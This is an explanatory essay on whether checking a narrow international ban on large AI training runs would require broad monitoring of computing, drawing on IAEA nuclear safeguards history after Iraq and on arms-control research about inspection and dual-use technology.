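# Does Verifying a Narrow AI Ban Require Broad Surveillance of Computing?

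## What a narrow ban is and why checking it might reach further

A narrow ban on artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid one defined activity worldwide, usually training AI models above a set size, and leave all other uses of computing unrestricted. Supporters see this narrowness as its main advantage. Critics reply that verification would have to be broader than the ban itself, because inspectors would need registers of computer chips, access to data centers and regular reports from firms that have never trained a large model.

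No government has signed such a ban, but on 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the companies that build the largest models asked the US government for something close to the tools it would need. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", called for US support for an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down later, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super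 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination against AI security risks and Trump opposed global rules. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Bessent announced that the two sides had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according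 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As reported, none of these understandings limits the training of AI models or gives one country a way to check on the other.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with the correct one, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with other examples millions of times. Developers call the whole computation a training run, and they use the same term for later runs that improve an existing model. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions, without changing its weights.

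Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. AI chips, such as the H200 from the American company Nvidia, are processors that do many of these operations at once. Much of the difficulty with checking a ban arises because a data center can use the same chips to train a model and to answer customers' questions. Governments already treat the chips as strategic goods. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to them, including access to chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Renting matters for any register of chips because the company that holds a chip may not know much about what its customer computes on it.

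A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 times 0.3. Engineers rate a chip by its FLOP per second, but the size of a training run is a total:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second on each chip × seconds

A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. That speed is the right order of magnitude for a current data-center chip. A hundred such chips would need almost four months. Real runs take longer because chips fall short of their rated speed, but a tenth as many chips would still need about ten times as long.

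A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which an agreement bans a training run or requires its owner to declare it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the threshold for its ban at 10^24 FLOP. This is low enough to cover existing models. By the estimates the paper uses, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A lower threshold can be crossed with fewer chips, so inspectors have to look for smaller stocks of them.

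FLOP are also an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what people worry about. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit would permit stronger models every year.

### What the ban forbids and what it leaves alone

Under such a ban, a hospital could keep using AI to read scans, a film studio could keep rendering on the same chips, and a university could train small models. Companies could keep selling their existing models. National parliaments could regulate all of this as strictly or loosely as they liked. Drafters can also add exceptions. The treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same 10^24 threshold, but its Article IV would let the treaty's governing council authorize larger runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

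The same article exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP from all oversight. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be lawful but would need approval and monitoring, so the draft as written already monitors lawful work down to a hundredth of the forbidden size. By the arithmetic above, one chip running for almost four months would enter that range. In *Proving the Negative*, the computer scientist Daley (2026) works through a milder rule, under which the United States and China would allow runs of any size as long as owners declare the large ones and open them to monitoring. The agreement is meant to provide warning, so that neither government has to fear a surprise.

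The usual argument for a worldwide ban is competition. "Pacing the Frontier" describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. But Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, wrote when he signed the statement that the United States and China, along with the countries that would follow them, would be enough to begin with, as thezvi records.

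A narrow ban is easier to justify and easier to negotiate. Most uses of AI do no harm beyond the country that permits them, so other countries have little claim to decide about them. Governments that disagree about speech, privacy and industrial policy can also agree on a rule about one activity more easily than on a code for a whole technology. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, as reported in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. A ban on one activity that leaves all other AI policy to each country requires such a government to give up as little as possible, provided that checking compliance does not take away the freedom the text leaves.

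### How far a ban reaches and how far its monitoring reaches

A law against drunk driving is narrow because it leaves sober people free to drive. But police who enforce it at a checkpoint stop every car, and most of the people they stop have done nothing wrong. The monitoring therefore affects far more people than the ban does. Most drivers tolerate this because the breath test measures only alcohol. If officers instead read drivers' messages and searched their luggage for bottles, the law would be just as narrow but much harder to live with.

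Intrusion can be measured by coverage, which is how many places and people the monitors watch, and by depth, which is how much they learn about each. A checkpoint with a breath test has wide coverage and very little depth. Whether AI monitoring could also reveal so little is an open technical question. It would need a property Daley calls filterability, meaning that the monitor gets the answer about compliance separately from everything else it could have learned. Some current designs collect a great deal before they filter. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps on the network cables between chips, whose records could identify every pass of data through a model, including the hardware used and the time. Under this design, that evidence would be examined on machines cut off from outside networks, so a rival government would not necessarily see the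 detailed records.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, while enforcement is what the other parties do after a breach. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It lists claims about AI that could be verified, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the uses of a model at inference time. Verifying a narrow ban requires evidence on just one of these, the size of training runs, but that evidence is hard to provide because a government has to show that no prohibited training run took place anywhere in its territory.

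Suppose a government declares ten data centers and states the largest training run at each. The declaration is correct if what it says about those ten sites is true, and complete if there is no eleventh site. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the ten listed sites, but they have to look beyond them to test completeness. The same need in nuclear inspections led states to adopt the Additional Protocol, the 1997 model agreement that widened what they tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and where its inspectors may go.

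### The objection in seven premises

Set out step by step, the case that a narrow ban needs broad surveillance goes like this.

1. Checking the sites that a country declares is not enough. A government that meant to cheat would leave the site off its list.
2. From outside, nobody can tell a banned run from lawful computing. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out, whereas the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A FLOP limit spares inspectors the judgment of whether a model is dangerous, but they still have to find out what the chips were doing.
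3. So inspectors must count all the hardware capable of a banned run, whoever owns it.
4. They must also inspect how the owners use it, and that discloses lawful work. By Daley's account, a monitor who wanted only the size of a run could also learn how fast a state can mobilize its computing, which facilities serve national security, and how a company organizes its most valuable process.
5. Better algorithms lower the computing that a dangerous model needs, so monitors must watch research too. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, methods that make AI development more efficient, or that allow training on consumer hardware, count as restricted research.
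6. Such powers grow once governments have granted them. An agency with a chip register and a right of entry can take on further tasks cheaply, and other departments will find uses for its records.
7. Nothing less would give enough assurance.

Therefore a ban on one activity requires broad surveillance of computing.

Premises 1 to 4 lead step by step from a single forbidden act to duties for everyone who owns capable hardware, so if one fails, the case for those after it is weaker. For instance, if power meters or satellites could identify a banned run, nobody would need to look inside the lawful data centers. Premise 5 extends coverage from machines to people and ideas, and it could be true or false however heavily chips are monitored. Premise 6 is a prediction about institutions, so evidence about hardware has little bearing on it.

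Premise 7 comes last, but the earlier premises depend on it, because each "must" in them assumes some standard of assurance. A government content to catch most large runs within weeks could manage with far less monitoring than one that insisted on catching every run in advance. Daley argues that instruments cannot settle which standard is right. Their limits can be measured, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. He also recognizes that this could go wrong, because opponents of an agreement can describe every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement cannot be verified.

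Someone can accept the conclusion and still support the ban. Scher and colleagues accept much of the reasoning, would track chips, monitor their use and restrict some research, and consider the risk of leaking sensitive information through verification worth taking. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also lean towards wide coverage, relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection as a backup. Daley expects some leakage under any design but thinks careful engineering and joint testing could keep it within bounds. Harack, Trager and colleagues are the most hopeful of these. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years, using narrow-purpose hardware and computations that protect private data.

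The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam signed "Pacing the Frontier" but hoped that the tools would not become sprawling or excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Ball had criticized a 2025 open letter against building superintelligence for lacking detail on how to carry out a moratorium, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* noted. He now supports preparing a plan, and thezvi, who wants the groundwork laid at once, is impatient with those who see "international tyranny" in any preparation for a deal, whatever its contents.

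## Checking for hidden activity: how nuclear inspection changed after Iraq

Premise 1 is that inspectors cannot rely on the list of sites a government gives them. Nuclear inspection is the best-documented test of this premise. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, all members except five promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The exceptions are the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. For about twenty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked compliance mainly by visiting the sites that governments had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had made the promise, had run a large secret weapons program during years of IAEA visits.

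### What governments declared and where inspectors could go

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a very high share of the isotope uranium-235, and a civilian nuclear industry can make both. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235. An enrichment plant raises the share to a few percent for power reactors, or to about 90 percent for weapons. Reactors create plutonium, and a reprocessing plant extracts it from the used fuel. Inspectors therefore track the material, a practice called safeguards.

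Before the treaty, the IAEA inspected only the particular reactors or batches of material that a government had agreed to let it check. The rules for reactors, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, allowed more visits to reactors that held more material and gave inspectors a right of access to the largest at all times.

The treaty led to a different instrument, the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. A government that signs such an agreement accepts checks on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons.

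The procedure resembles an audit. The government sends the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and a description of each facility, including the layout and the route that material takes through it. The IAEA divides the facilities into zones where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each zone it then compares the accounts with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

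Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. Its book inventory is 550 kg. If a count finds 548 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. The formal result of an inspection is the amount unaccounted for in each zone, with its margin of error.

The agreement also caps the time inspectors may spend at a plant, and the cap depends on how much material the plant handles. The unit is the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material that is closer to bomb grade. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts as its weight times the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg enriched to 90 percent makes 81 effective kilograms, while 100 kg enriched to 4 percent makes only 0.16. For a plant that handles more than five effective kilograms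 of plutonium, or of uranium enriched above 5 percent, the yearly ceiling in days of one inspector's work is

30 × √E

where E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The ceiling for such a plant never falls below 450 days. A plant with an E of 400 could receive up to 600 days, or two inspectors for the whole of a 300-day working year. A reactor could receive 50. A building with no declared material does not enter the calculation at all.

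Even at declared plants, routine inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points", where measurements would be enough to follow the material. Some governments feared industrial espionage when they negotiated the text between 1969 and 1971, according to *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The same worry shows in other parts of the model agreement, which lets the IAEA ask only for the minimum information it needs and requires it to be willing to study sensitive drawings on the government's premises without taking them away. Compared with the older rules, the comprehensive agreement widened coverage from chosen facilities to a country's entire stock, but it gave up the right to enter the largest reactors at any time.

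This approach relied on its designers' belief, as DFAT's paper describes it, that most states could not afford a second, secret set of plants for making bomb material, and that outsiders would easily notice one if it were built. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to take material from its declared plants, where the accounts would show a loss. If the designers were right, checking that declarations were correct would also be most of what was needed to check that they were complete.

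Comprehensive safeguards agreements gave the IAEA both a right and an obligation to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whether or not the government had declared it. But in practice the IAEA could inspect and monitor only what governments had declared, according to Kerr and Nikitin's (2017) report to the US Congress, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

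### What inspectors missed in Iraq and North Korea

Major parts of Iraq's program were well away from its declared sites and had no obvious connection with them. According to DFAT's paper, traditional inspections would probably never have found these parts. Iraq did other secret work at the declared sites, in buildings inspectors could not enter because their access was limited to the strategic points.

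The discovery of Iraq's program depended on a war and on techniques that inspectors did not use at the time. Analysts found the first evidence that Iraq had been enriching uranium in microscopic particles on the clothes of foreign hostages it had held. Satellite pictures helped trace the rest of the program. IAEA teams working with a United Nations commission then uncovered what annual inspections had left "virtually undetected", in Kerr and Nikitin's words.

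These two kinds of hiding place call for different remedies. A right to enter every building on a declared site would have exposed the work hidden there, but a right to enter the remote plants would have been useless until someone learned that they existed. DFAT's paper likewise says that stronger rights of access are unlikely to help today if the IAEA has no information pointing to a particular place.

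The IAEA already had one way to go beyond declared sites. Under INFCIRC/153, it may seek a special inspection if it considers the information from the government and from routine visits insufficient to do its job. Such an inspection can take inspectors anywhere in the country, but the IAEA must first consult the government, and the extra access comes "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, or to arbitrators. The Board can demand immediate action when it finds the matter essential and urgent.

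In 1993 the IAEA sought a special inspection in North Korea to investigate a suspected undeclared activity. When DFAT's paper appeared, more than eleven years after the 1997 reforms, that was still the only time the IAEA had used the power for this purpose. The paper finds the reasons unclear but suggests that the longer the IAEA went without using the power, the more people saw it as a last resort. Board members had said in 1992 that special inspections should take place only on "rare occasions", and the hostile circumstances of the North Korean case probably strengthened that view.

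A special inspection starts from a suspicion, and before 1991 the IAEA had few ways of forming one because it relied so heavily on what each government chose to declare. Greater willingness to use its existing powers might therefore not have been enough, though DFAT's paper treats the IAEA's reluctance as a matter of policy. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page similarly says that safeguards had worked well for declared material, but that Iraq and North Korea showed the IAEA was poorly equipped to find anything else.

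### Programme 93+2

Beginning in 1992, the Board reaffirmed that safeguards had to give assurance that declarations were complete as well as correct. At the end of 1993 the IAEA's staff presented a plan for doing so. They called it Programme 93+2 because they expected to finish it in two years, but it took closer to four.

According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the staff divided their proposals into two groups in June 1995. Part 1 contained everything they thought existing agreements already allowed, such as asking earlier for the designs of new plants, studying satellite pictures and collecting published information. It also included making more use of unannounced inspections, which the 1972 text had permitted.

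The most important item in Part 1 was environmental sampling, the technique that had exposed Iraq. An inspector wipes a surface, and a laboratory looks for particles that show what kind of nuclear work has gone on nearby. The IAEA takes baseline samples to establish a plant's normal signature, then compares later samples with it. If an enrichment plant declares only low-enriched uranium and a wipe picks up highly enriched particles, the operator needs to explain where they came from. By the end of June 1997, inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five countries and at 39 hot cells in 26 countries. Hot cells are shielded rooms where operators handle very radioactive material by remote control.

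Part 1 required no new agreements with governments, but it greatly increased what the IAEA could learn. Some of the changes were also expected to save inspectors' time. The IAEA shared work with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, and tested cameras and sensors that sent readings from storage vaults in Switzerland and the United States. Part 2 contained the measures that IAEA staff believed required new legal authority, mainly for obtaining information about and access to parts of the nuclear industry that declarations had left out.

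Amending every agreement would have been slow, so the staff drafted a protocol that governments could add to their existing ones. After two discussion drafts, the Board set up a committee in June 1996 to negotiate the text. Sixty-one countries took part in each of its first three sessions, and the third included 26 meetings in twelve days. The committee agreed on a draft in April 1997, and the Board approved it on 15 May as the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540.

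### What the Protocol added

Article 2 sets out what a government must tell the IAEA. The list follows the nuclear industry well beyond the places that hold nuclear material:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, wherever the government funds, authorizes or controls it
- a general description of every building on a nuclear site, with its use, its contents if these are not obvious, and a map
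- the scale of operations at every location that carries out one of fifteen listed activities, among them making centrifuge parts, reactor control rods and nuclear-grade graphite
- the location and capacity of uranium mines, which the 1972 text had left outside safeguards
- each export of specified nuclear equipment, with the quantity and the place of intended use
- approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years

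The government must make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain wastes. A government draws the boundary of each site itself and might be tempted to leave a building just outside it. Article 2 therefore lets the IAEA ask what goes on at places outside the boundary that the agency thinks may be connected with the site. Most of the first declaration is due within 180 days, with updates every May and reports on equipment exports every quarter.

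Articles 4 and 5 of the Protocol cover visits, which it calls complementary access. Inspectors may go anywhere on a declared site to check for anything undeclared. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already on the site for an inspection, they can ask to see another building with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This closes the gap that Iraq used when it worked in buildings next to the ones being inspected.

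Inspectors have a weaker right of access to factories and laboratories that appear in the declaration only because of their listed work or research. They may go there to resolve an inconsistency or a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete.

Under Article 5.c, the IAEA can name any location in the rest of the country and ask to take environmental samples there, such as soil, water or dust. If the results don't resolve the question, Article 6 allows inspectors to look around and use radiation detectors, but they need the government's agreement for anything further. To find a hidden plant like Iraq's, the IAEA would still have to know where to send inspectors.

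Article 9 would partly remove that difficulty by providing for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water or vegetation at many places to look for signs of nuclear work across a region. Under the Protocol, the IAEA may not seek this until the Board has approved the method and the procedures. Five years later, nobody had brought such arrangements before the Board, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

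### The limits in the same text

The document that gave the IAEA more information also limited how the agency could check that information. Under Article 4.a, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify what governments declare under Article 2. It cannot, for example, inspect every declared rotor factory and research laboratory each year. Most declared locations are therefore unlikely ever to be inspected unless something about what the government reported looks wrong.

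When something looks wrong, the government gets a chance to explain before the IAEA asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The request must be in writing and give reasons. Visits take place in working hours unless the government agrees otherwise, and officials may accompany the inspectors as long as this does not slow the inspectors down. A government that cannot provide access to a listed factory, or to a place the IAEA has named for sampling, must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

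Article 7 allows managed access, meaning a government can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, meet safety rules or prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. A list agreed between the U.S. State Department and the IAEA includes clearing papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and, in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas. These arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is present, but inspectors still depend on the government to let them in.

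Article 15 requires the IAEA to keep a strict system for protecting confidential information, including rules for its staff and procedures for handling leaks. The Board must approve the system and review it periodically. In March 1997, two months before approving the Protocol, the Board endorsed the system in general but asked for stronger protection. The definition of research in Article 18 also excludes theoretical and basic science and work on medical and agricultural uses, so a physicist studying the nucleus has nothing to report, but an engineer designing a better centrifuge does.

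### What the nuclear-weapon states kept out

Countries with comprehensive agreements that adopt the Protocol must accept all of it. The five nuclear-weapon states could choose which measures to accept, and each told the Board its choices on 15 May 1997. According to DFAT's paper, these five countries lawfully hold nuclear material that they have no duty to declare, so the purpose of inspections there cannot be to find undeclared material. Their declarations are meant instead to show what other countries are buying from them or doing with them.

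According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, China offered information on its exports, imports and joint work with countries that have no nuclear weapons, but did not offer inspectors a right of access. Russia also offered information about exports and cooperation, along with a place to test new inspection methods. France promised both information and access where its work involved countries without nuclear weapons, and its delegate said that a nuclear-weapon state could not, by definition, be suspected of secret activity. Britain took a similar approach and promised to admit inspectors to any location about which it had supplied information.

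The United States went furthest, accepting the whole text with a single exception for activities of direct national security significance. That exception is large because, according to the U.S. State Department's analysis, the United States has "sole discretion" to decide when it applies. American officials can leave a location out of the declaration or turn inspectors away, and they intended to refuse environmental sampling at every present or former weapons production site. They also planned to declare only unclassified activities that they could give the IAEA enough access to check.

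The United States had no obligation to accept any of this, but the analysis gives a commercial reason for doing so. When countries without nuclear weapons were weighing the original treaty, some worried that inspections would burden their industries and reveal their secrets while American companies were exempt. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open civilian American plants to the IAEA. The State Department considers that offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. Its officials also believed that the American signature on the Protocol had helped persuade many others to sign.

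India, which had stayed out of the treaty, and Cuba both argued that the Protocol could not apply to countries with the older agreements covering single facilities. Cuba's delegate called the regime highly discriminatory. His complaint is relevant to a ban on large training runs because the most thorough nuclear inspections apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the United States and China set their own terms for inspection. A training ban would have to bind those two first, and the nuclear record contains no example of either accepting checks on that scale.

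### A factory that makes rotor tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, in a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor tube. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, which leaves a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 near the center. An enrichment plant uses many thousands of these machines. A factory can make the tubes without ever holding any uranium.

Before 1997, safeguards did not cover this factory. The 1972 text defines a facility as one of several kinds of nuclear plant, or as a place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, and the factory was neither. Its government had no material there to report, no design to submit and no strategic point to agree on. The factory could sell tubes to a secret enrichment plant nearby without making a false entry in its accounts. If the IAEA heard a rumor, its only formal way in was a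 special inspection.

The factory's work is first on the Protocol's list of fifteen activities. An annex describes the product as a cylinder 75 to 400 millimeters across, with walls no thicker than 12 millimeters, made of high-strength steel, aluminium alloy or fiber composite and specially designed or prepared for the purpose. The government must tell the IAEA where the factory is and how much it makes. If the company exports tubes, the government must report the quantity and destination every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm the delivery.

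Suppose a country declares that it makes 5,000 tubes a year. Its export reports account for 3,000, and its declared enrichment plant installed 1,000. Inspectors can see that 1,000 tubes are unaccounted for before anyone visits the factory. The negotiators had this kind of arithmetic in mind. A note in the annex says that centrifuge plants need so many of these parts that quantities "can provide an important indication of end use".

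The IAEA would first ask for an explanation, which might be that the company had scrapped faulty tubes or built up stock. If the answer did not settle the matter, inspectors could ask to visit on 24 hours' notice. They could look around, read the relevant production and shipping records, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium, which should not be there. The company could ask its government to arrange for its machines to be covered, because its method of shaping rotors is valuable to competitors and could help a nuclear weapons program.

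The change is modest for the factory's owners. In an ordinary year they give their government a few figures. But they are now under international monitoring, though they did nothing to cause it.

### The same ban with a wider check

The treaty prohibited the same activities in 1997 as in 1991, so no country gave up any activity by signing the Protocol. Making rotor tubes, for example, remained lawful. But governments that signed had to report on mines, factories, laboratories and plans that inspectors had previously ignored, and to give inspectors access to many more places. Although Iraq and North Korea had prompted the reform, the new duties applied to every country that adopted it. By March 2023 the Protocol was in force in 141 countries, according to the IAEA.

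Some people asked early on whether the IAEA had exceeded its mandate to verify nuclear material by taking an interest in places that had none. DFAT's paper argues that the IAEA can conclude that a country has declared all its material only if it looks at wider evidence, such as who is making centrifuges. This is persuasive, but critics make the same argument about narrow bans in general, that once inspectors have to show that nothing is missing, anything that could point to a missing item becomes relevant.

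In 1997 India's delegate, Mr. Tiwari, feared that a few cases of secret activity would serve as "springboards" for making the whole system needlessly intrusive and expensive. He wanted the IAEA to see how Part 1 worked before going on to Part 2. That sequence was reasonable. Sampling at the strategic points might have picked up traces from the buildings next door, and so perhaps revealed some of Iraq's program without any new authority. It is much less likely to have exposed the remote plants.

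Premise 1 therefore holds, at least where a government can cheat at sites it hasn't declared. The nuclear case gives less support to the rest of the argument. Monitoring spread along the supply chain for bomb material, but only as far as equipment made specially for nuclear work. Dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, stayed off the Protocol's lists, although DFAT's paper supported adding them. AI chips are dual-use goods, so a register of them would go further than nuclear inspection did after Iraq.

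## Why some bans can be checked from a distance and others cannot

The leading naval powers agreed at Washington in 1922 to limit their battleships without giving anyone the right to inspect shipyards. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Between the wars the same governments also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so checking would have required inspections, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how few munitions the country had. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this contrast to explain why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others.

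Under premise 2, outsiders cannot tell a banned training run from lawful computing, so AI training belongs in the same class as the aircraft.

### Two properties of a banned technology

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe single out two properties that affect whether this overlap defeats arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high when the two versions differ in size or shape, come from separate production lines, are kept in different kinds of places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is high for drones and low for nuclear technology, which has few uses besides arming missiles and generating power, mostly at sites set apart from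 other activity.

Low distinguishability increases the amount of monitoring an agreement needs. High integration increases the harm that monitoring does, because an inspector who enters a busy plant to look at one product sees the others too. Vaynman and Volpe score 24 military technologies on both properties. Some technologies changed over time, so the study has 29 episodes, which fall out like this:

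| | Easy to tell from civilian versions | Hard to tell from civilian versions |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements in 2 of 2 episodes | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, early rockets and others: agreements in 3 of 6 |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft, artillery and others: agreements in 16 of 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries | Cyber weapons, recent drones, later satellites, biological weapons, motor vehicles: an agreement in 1 of 5, without verification |

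The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves, and they counted loose limits as well as outright bans as agreements. They also left out components such as microprocessors, which are not weapons on their own, so AI chips are not in the data. They expected most of the excluded technologies to fall in the bottom right-hand cell.

Limits on a technology can become easier to check from a distance, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1962 American analysts reported that the Soviet space program and the Soviet missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. When the two governments discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the United States therefore wanted to inspect both programs, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known pads. The United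 States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits that they checked by satellite.

Vaynman co-wrote both papers, but they explain this success differently. In the earlier one, she and Coe credit better satellites. In the later one, she and Volpe argue that the missiles had come to look different, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that pointed to the physical differences. Both changes probably helped. The distinction matters for AI because better sensors are of little use if a banned run looks the same as a lawful one.

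### What an inspection gives away

If watching from outside is not enough, a government can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so often refuse, given that an arms race costs both sides money. They model two rivals, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for gains that come later, the first government keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

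Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

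With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the right side is 4, and a τ of one third is enough. Raising G to 100 makes the right side 9, and τ then has to be almost 0.9. Someone who believes that a lead in AI would be decisive is in effect assuming a very large G, and will want near certainty that a violation would be discovered.

Inspections can raise τ to any level, but they also give the rival information that would help it in a war. Above some level of access, the rival would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is no more than the most that is safe to give. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict between deterring cheating and staying safe the transparency–security trade-off. They prove that without it the two sides could always find a workable agreement, however tempting it was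 to cheat.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, five years after the Gulf War, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Inspecting that office, or the palaces where he lived, could have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support the view that he obstructed inspectors out of fear for his safety, but it is much harder to establish that the 2003 war would not have happened without that fear.

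The only losses in the model are of military advantage. It leaves out harm to a company's trade secrets and to the privacy of people whose work an inspector happens to see, so an arrangement that satisfied both governments could still be the broad surveillance that critics of a narrow ban have in mind.

Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the powers between the wars could have banned all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies might then have been enough to check compliance, because nobody would have had to tell an army truck from a farm truck, but the economic cost could have been prohibitive. Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover such bargains. By the same reasoning, a ban on large AI data centers would be easier to check than a ban on large training runs, but it would also prevent lawful computing that the narrow ban is supposed to protect.

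### Underground tests and a missile factory's gate

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect an underground explosion, but seismologists could not always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the doubtful sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that both numbers were political judgments and that no technical expert had produced either. The treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

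The negotiators had, in effect, limited the ban to the part they could check without inspections. Sensors have since improved, and the organization set up for a later, complete test ban has a monitoring system of 337 facilities. But the 1963 treaty was possible because the tests it covered differed visibly from anything else people do in the atmosphere or the sea. The drafters of an AI ban could narrow it in a similar way only if some class of training runs stood out as clearly.

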